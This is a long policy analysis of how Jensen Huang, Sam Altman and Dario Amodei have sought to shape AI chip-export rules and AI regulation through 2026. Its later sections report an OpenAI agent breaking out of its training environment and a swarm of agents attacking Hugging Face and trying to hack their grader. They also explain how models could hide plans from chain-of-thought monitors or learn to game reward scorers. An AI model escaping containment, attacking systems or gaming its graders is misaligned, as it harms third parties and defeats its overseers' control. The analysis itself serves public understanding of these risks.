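US policy on the H20 was unsettled, and the government reversed its ban on the chip after three months, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In March, Anthropic (2025) had told the White House that powerful AI could arrive as early as late 2026 and asked it to restrict the H20. The ban followed about five weeks later. But officials had been considering it since the Biden administration, and leaders of the House committee on China had asked for it in January, so Amodei's company was at most one of several influences on the decision.

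The limits dropped from the defence act came from the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the bill in October 2025. Anthropic supported it, as did Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of chips. Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it. Huang told reporters on 3 December that it would hurt the United States, and the final text, released within days, omitted it.

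### Huang's meetings with Trump

Huang got three of the decisions he wanted within a week of seeing the president. This alone is weak evidence of his influence, because a president may invite a chief executive to discuss something he has already decided. Huang's sworn testimony of 1 December 2026 is stronger evidence. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that he told members of Congress Trump had first asked for half of the proceeds from the H200. Huang suggested 15 per cent and accepted 25, a negotiation he could not have conducted in an essay. On sales of $10 billion, the difference between 50 and 25 per cent is worth $2.5 billion to Nvidia.

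*Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang named Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as his main contacts in the government. He spoke to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by phone and alone. He said he routinely deletes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any from Trump or Lutnick. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning which arguments he used. Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom after someone in the administration asked for its support, though Huang testified that the request did not come from Trump.

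Huang's access to Trump did not always get him the policy he wanted. After he attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner in early April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20, but the government imposed the restriction anyway. That autumn, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, all of whom also had access to Trump, had jointly talked him out of offering Blackwell chips to China's leader, Xi Jinping.

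Huang's public argument probably helped him too. In July 2025 Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, a cruder version of what Huang had been saying about software. Bloomberg reported that officials approved the H200 partly because they believed Huawei already had comparable systems. They may have got this idea from Huang, in interviews or in person, or from Sacks, who often made the same case. The administration also had other motives. Lutnick linked the H20 to a trade deal over rare earths, minerals that American factories need from China, and Trump clearly liked the revenue.

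Amodei had much less personal access than Huang. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a February opinion article, made Huang's argument about lost markets and said Amodei "definitely is not with us". It quoted a former Trump official who called Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials". Two days after the article appeared, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Amodei may have shared the byline of the 2025 op-ed with Pottinger to reach Republicans who would not listen to Amodei alone.

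### Beijing's veto

Huang's success in Washington brought Nvidia few sales. The Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of them were H200s, according to Cameron. But the entries read "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

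China had discouraged its companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, reportedly in part because Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted its leaders. A year later it was allowing H200 imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). That is about 3 per cent of the number the United States had approved. The two companies had to keep most of the rest of their allowance outside the mainland. Those chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

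Beijing's caution weakens Huang's argument. He wants to keep China dependent on American chips, but Chinese officials know this and can refuse to buy them. They can also buy just enough to get through a shortage while Huawei catches up, in which case the United States would have supplied China with computing power and still lost the market to Huawei.

### The scandal of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Mollman cites an official who said the Justice Department had nothing to suggest that Huang or his company had broken the law.

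Four days later the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with exceptions for American companies. The rule closed much of the gap in Amodei's argument. But the House had already passed a bill on remote access (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026), and the scandal gave officials an urgent reason to act.

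The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. This was unusual because the bureau is part of Lutnick's department. Lutnick, Huang's closest contact in the cabinet, had apparently lost control of the subject, at least for the moment.

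Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company would stop selling the H200 in China, although the United States still allowed it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Huang's relationship with President Trump helped him win reinstatement by the board on 23 November, and the White House said Trump had been "totally involved". But on 1 December Huang still described China as a market that Nvidia had "left behind".

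In the same interview, Huang said it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The two Republican chairmen who questioned him want Congress to pass a law on export controls this year. One candidate is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review licences for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence act in July, as WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes, Huang will have to persuade members of Congress as well as the president.

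## Sam Altman's proposals from licensing to limits on superintelligence

Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his advice to governments several times, whereas Huang and Amodei each kept to one position on chips. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In November 2026 he proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities.

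### The licensing agency of 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. The agency would also set safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

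He also suggested which models should need a licence. The ability to persuade or manipulate people, or influence their beliefs, would be "a good threshold", he said, and the ability to help create new biological agents would be "a great threshold". He thought the amount of computing power used on a model would be the easiest threshold to set, though perhaps not the best. He added that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, also argued for a licensing agency at the hearing, and in July he and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill for a commission that would license the largest online platforms.

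Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took the idea further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the power to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. They also suggested that developers might agree, backed by the new authority, to limit how much the best models improved each year.

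They exempted models below "a significant capability threshold" and thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. Their plan would have barely burdened OpenAI at first, but it could have burdened the company heavily later if OpenAI had reached the threshold before anyone else and failed the tests. The exemption also weakens the charge that Altman wanted licences to keep out start-ups, although any start-up that caught up with OpenAI would eventually have needed one.

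In Europe, where legislators already had a draft law, OpenAI was asking for less regulation. In September 2022 it had given EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk in itself, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses. TIME obtained the paper from the European Commission and reported in June 2023 that several of OpenAI's proposed changes had later appeared in the European Parliament's text. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for them. Altman also applied some public pressure in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

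The two positions are compatible because the AI Act would have put duties on products OpenAI was already selling, whereas the licences Altman proposed were for models nobody had built. But a company protecting its current revenue would also have taken both.

### Why Congress did not require licences

Congress came closest to Altman's idea in September 2023. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the hearing, and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license and audit the developers of the most advanced models. The framework resembled both Altman's list and the blueprint Microsoft had published in May.

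The framework had powerful opponents, including investors like Marc Andreessen and companies that released open-weight models. After holding their own meetings on AI, Senate leaders published a roadmap in May 2024 that did not recommend licensing. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs but not to ask for permission, and Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office.

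Altman had also left others to define exactly which models would need a licence, the hardest part of writing a licensing law. He had given examples but no precise limits, and there was no agreed way to measure some capabilities, such as how persuasive a model is. He offered a list of ideas rather than draft clauses like those Eric Schmidt's commission had sent Congress.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would make developers put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. By then Altman opposed requiring government approval before release. The bill has not become law.

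### Coalitions, data centres and state laws

In July 2024 Altman was writing less about losing control of AI and more about who would control it. According to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, he called this the "urgent question of our time" in a Washington Post op-ed and argued that the world had to choose between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI". He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of like-minded countries. The coalition would need better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear policies on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for developing AI.

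The IAEA was still a possible model for an international body, but so was ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates internet addresses and cannot inspect laboratories or stop companies from releasing anything.

In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who volunteered to work with a federal body on testing. It also wanted to keep the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and it asked the government to speed up data centre construction and promote American AI abroad. It presented DeepSeek's success as a reason to hurry. Altman's 2023 proposal would have required developers to get government permission, while this one let them choose whether to take part and offered them legal relief if they did.

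When Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him what would happen if America adopted European-style approval before release. Altman called the idea "disastrous". He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework because he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. That September, Cruz toured OpenAI's data centre in Texas and held a question-and-answer session with Altman, as shown in a photograph published with Chalfant's article.

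The government did much of what OpenAI wanted. The Action Plan of July 2025 supported faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies, and Trump's order that December targeted state AI laws. But many companies had made the same requests, so it is hard to tell from this how much OpenAI contributed.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) set out two approaches to regulation. Models at about the current level should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and no "50-state patchwork". Superintelligence might develop too quickly for ordinary regulation to do much, so leading developers would need shared safety standards and close cooperation with several governments. The company also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. On the same day, Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at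 about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

In April 2026 Altman published a blueprint for reducing AI's risks and dealing with its economic effects. Chalfant reports that he called its contents "people-first policy ideas". They included a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI, and trials of a four-day working week. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, told Chalfant it was a "dangerous fantasy" to think anyone could regulate AI without working closely with its makers. While Altman was offering Congress ideas for regulation, Brockman, a donor to that super PAC, was helping to pay for advertisements against a legislator who had written AI regulation.

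### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman made their most ambitious proposal since 2023 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay on slowing AI development. Much AI safety research aims at alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Altman and Brockman argued that alignment would not be enough, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

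*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles of their proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

The software developer Manton Reece, in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), contrasts this with Amodei's essay. Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes. A limit on speed would eventually allow an AI of any ability, while a limit on ability would stop developers at the same point no matter how slowly they reached it.

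The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which may reveal a plan to cheat on a test, for example. This works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and a more capable model might hide its plan or not need to write one. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers wait at the first limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

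OpenAI wanted the limits to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. Constantin reports that in September the company had paused work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Frank Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if somebody else were in charge of it. The criticism is partly fair, but OpenAI did pause, and its competitors did not stop as a result.

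### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a huge collection of documents.

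Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every position in a text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. We then look at the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower numbers are better. Suppose two models read a short line of computer code:

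| Token that came next | Older model's probability | −ln *p* | Newer model's probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **1.04** | | **0.69** |
| **Perplexity** | | **2.83** | | **2.00** |

The newer model's perplexity of 2 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

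A model that can predict the next line of a proof has probably learned something about mathematics. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from training a good predictor, and that other techniques make use of what is already there.

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Some reports call these figures perplexities, but perplexity cannot be lower than 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the table does, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Because this gain multiplies with each token, the later model would give the real text of a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 would.

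### Jared Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

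Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to science problems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning.

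OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could still have built GPT-5.2.

Kaplan also expected that a limit on loss would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can learn to win its scorer's approval without doing the task properly, so the limit might slow safer progress while speeding up riskier progress.

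He thought loss was also too easy to game. Each company's figures come from its own private code, so they can't be compared. Even on the same text, a model's average loss per token depends on how it divides words into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the file into 100 tokens averages 0.90, while one that uses 80 longer tokens averages about 1.13 and looks much weaker. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but developers would still need a common test text that no model had seen in training.

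Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections count more against using loss alone than against the whole plan. Loss can also reflect improvements that the EU's threshold misses, because the threshold counts the calculations used in training. A more efficient training method can produce a better model, with lower loss, from the same number of calculations. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

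A more basic difficulty is that Altman and Brockman wanted limits relative to human ability, which perplexity does not measure. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token, so by this measure AI overtook people years ago. Developers would therefore need to know which abilities appear at which level of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted this for the models OpenAI has already built.

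### No number, enforcer or law

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. Pachocki did not give a number either. Waiting to set one may have been sensible, because a number means little until companies can compare their scores. The lack of an enforcer is harder to defend, because a company that secretly breaks a shared limit would gain on its rivals. OpenAI wants shared limits because of the same competition, in which a company that stops alone loses ground.

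In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could revoke licences and an international body that could inspect laboratories. In 2026 he wanted developers to make a promise, and he mentioned official settings in which they might discuss it. In September he had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, and he suggested that perplexity could help companies keep the promises they had made in the White House accord. Even if all the companies agreed, a law could still be useful, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may be breaking antitrust rules.

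Kaplan's answer to the checking problem was to put independent evaluators inside each company. Altman had already agreed to this in September, when Amodei proposed it. He called it "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, in a reply Reece quotes in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). The two companies therefore agree more about checking than the dispute over perplexity suggests, though neither has said what an evaluator could do about a violation other than report it.

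We cannot tell whether Kaplan's objections serve Anthropic's commercial interests. A limit on loss would hurt whichever company reached it first, and outsiders do not know which one that would be because the two companies measure loss on different code.

### Self-interest or changing circumstances

Altman's changes of position could have followed OpenAI's interests, or they could have followed the technology and the politics of the time.

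| Date | OpenAI's position | Technology and politics |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A clear lead with GPT-4; Microsoft as a major investor; about $260,000 spent on federal lobbying that year | ChatGPT six months old; senators from both parties interested in an agency |
| July 2024 | Anthropic, Google and Meta close behind; about $1.76 million spent on lobbying that year; a growing need for electricity and chips | A presidential election campaign; more talk of a race with China |
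| March–May 2025 | A partner in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres; a $40 billion funding round | DeepSeek's success; a new president who had cancelled Biden's AI order |
| April 2026 | More than $100 billion of new funding; Brockman's donations to Leading the Future | Public fear of AI; midterm elections approaching |
| November 2026 | Strong competition from Anthropic | AI agents escaping from tests and solving famous mathematical problems |

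Politics and self-interest explain Altman's turn against government approval between 2023 and 2025 better than the technology does. Models became much more capable in those two years, which should have made him keener on licensing. But the new administration was never going to create a licensing agency, and OpenAI was committing itself to enormous data centres, which made delaying a release more expensive. Because both pushed Altman in the same direction at the same time, readers cannot tell from his public statements how much each mattered.

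OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is more useful evidence because it began in 2022, before the political change. The company was already resisting strict rules for products it sold when Altman asked the Senate for licences. This suggests that his 2025 testimony was closer to what OpenAI had wanted all along for its existing products.

Technology better explains the proposals of late 2026. A year earlier, before its agents broke out of their tests, OpenAI had written that the field might need to slow down near recursive self-improvement. In early September, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). In a statement that began in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at leading AI companies also asked the US government to help develop ways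 to deliberately slow automated AI development. They included Sutskever, who had written the 2023 essay with Altman and Brockman and now runs a rival company.

OpenAI could also gain from a shared limit if a competitor was pulling ahead. In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and an upcoming stock market listing. But OpenAI also made sacrifices for its position. It paused its best models, although only after a security failure, and published figures that let rivals see how far its pretraining has advanced.

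OpenAI has usually been more enthusiastic about strict rules described in general terms than about specific texts. It sought changes to the EU's draft rules and opposed California's SB 1047, though it agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. This record fits well with Amba Kak's explanation that chief executives try to steer regulation because they can no longer oppose all of it. If Altman backed a bill with a numerical threshold and a penalty, that would be good evidence against her explanation.

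OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. In its November 2025 post, the company partly explains Altman's reversal on licensing by arguing that current models need few new rules. But the agency he described in 2023 was for models above a high threshold, and the post does not explain why those models should no longer need a licence.

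## Dario Amodei's essays on regulation and the White House accord

Dario Amodei has asked for stricter regulation over time. In June 2025 he wanted a law requiring AI developers to disclose how they test their models. On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after he called for slower AI development, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. By November he wanted a law that would let the government stop developers from training new models. Sam Altman, by contrast, asked for government licensing in 2023 and for an agreement among companies in 2026.

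### From disclosure to blocked releases

"Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's long essay of October 2024, is mostly about AI's potential benefits. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and also discussed mental illness, poverty, democracy and work. The essay proposes little regulation, but Amodei had already told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. He compared the models with cars and aeroplanes, and wanted outside experts and government specialists to run some of the tests.

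In a June 2025 New York Times op-ed, Amodei called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious dangers, what they do about any they find, and why they think a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of this kind, so the law would mainly have kept them from dropping those policies later. He added that a federal standard could replace state laws.

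A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had settled for disclosure. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law. The argument is sensible, but it fits poorly with his 2023 testimony, when he already thought testing before release was worth requiring. Politics probably mattered too, since he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible".

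Amodei (2026) set out the risks of AI at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January. He warned against "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious view of AI risk, and complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He still wanted lawmakers to start with transparency.

By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities, and he expected biological risks to follow. Under his proposal, developers would have to submit frontier models for testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the four risks he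 wanted tests for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. His proposal went further than an executive order President Trump had just signed. Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net for people who lose work to AI.

### The September essay

Amodei (2026) next called for slowing AI development, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

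He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. With current models, he argued, even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
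3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. These "embedded evaluators" would have permanent access, much the same as that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. An ordinary audit depends far more on what the company chooses to show. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

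### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which also lists what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done by itself |
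|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports, with some passages removed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
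| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much better model can help improve the next | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

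The fifth principle resembles the limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the same day, except that Amodei wants it backed by law. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei considered two ways of pacing development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could hold back a model until its safeguards catch up. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards a company for making its model safer. A federal standards centre would decide when a pause was necessary.

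Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so states could set stricter rules in most areas. In 2025 he had been willing to let a federal standard replace state rules. He thought a company that complied with the law should still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both the federal floor and liability, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

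### Fourteen days or sixty

The waiting period is supposed to slow recursive self-improvement. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its researchers cannot use a new frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable, though they can use it for safety and security work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer.

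The delay sets research back by less than its full length, because work continues in the meantime. If a company finished a model that would double the speed of its research, its researchers would spend a 14-day wait using the old model and get half as much done as they would with the new one, losing about seven days of progress. With a 60-day wait, they would lose about 30.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of both waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later if companies waited 60 days after each new model, and 37 days later if they waited 14 days. On the same trend, a 90-day wait would add about six months at most. The exact figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but they are well short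 of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The law he wants would therefore have to achieve most of that delay through the fifth principle, or through the agency's power to lengthen the wait.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculated that if there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer control its models, waiting 14 days each time adds up to 84 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objected most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do.

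Amodei thinks a unilateral stop would give the lead to less careful developers. He wrote that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That explains the gap between 14 days and 60, since a company that waited 60 days after every model could soon fall behind. But only people who already believe that AI is safer with Anthropic among the leaders will find this persuasive.

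Neither version of the wait has a clear trigger. Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and under the proposed law someone would have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Without a good definition, a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never have to wait.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei credited Anthropic with "helping to pass" transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

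Anthropic had a clear effect on the earlier bill. In July 2024 it sent legislators a letter offering support if they made certain changes, and Wiener accepted several of them. The amended bill no longer created a new state agency for frontier models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is good evidence of influence, because the request came first and the sponsor acknowledged it. But the influence came through a letter rather than an essay, and the changes weakened the bill.

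Amodei's writing probably had less influence on SB 53. The expert group that Newsom set up after his veto had recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and outside assessment in a draft report in March 2025, eleven weeks before Amodei's op-ed appeared on 5 June. Anthropic published a detailed proposal for transparency rules on 7 July, and Wiener added similar rules to his bill two days later, but he said his amendments followed the group's recommendations.

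Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the final vote, and was the first major AI developer to do so. By then legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits, and the endorsement can't have had much effect on the text. It may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could point to a leading company that was willing to accept the law. He also had his own reason to sign, because the bill was based on advice he had commissioned.

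Amodei's claim about New York is weaker. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The day after it passed, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that the company had taken no official position, and complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill didn't apply to smaller companies. Anthropic praised the law in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it with changes that included much lower fines. So the company may have helped secure her signature or shape those changes, but legislators had passed the bill without its support.

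The Illinois law goes further than the other two. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law will require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic's support for it fits the stricter position Amodei took in 2026.

### The accord's four layers

Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, only one of which closely resembles a step in Amodei's September plan.

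| The accord | Closest match in Amodei's three steps |
|---|---|
| Layer 1: controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | None, though similar incidents were one of his reasons for the plan |
| Layer 2: an internal team that checks whether the controls work | None |
| Layer 3: an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Step 1, but he wanted permanent, employee-like access |
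| Layer 4: an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports | None |
| Regular meetings between the companies on safety standards | Part of step 2, without any limit on the rate of progress |
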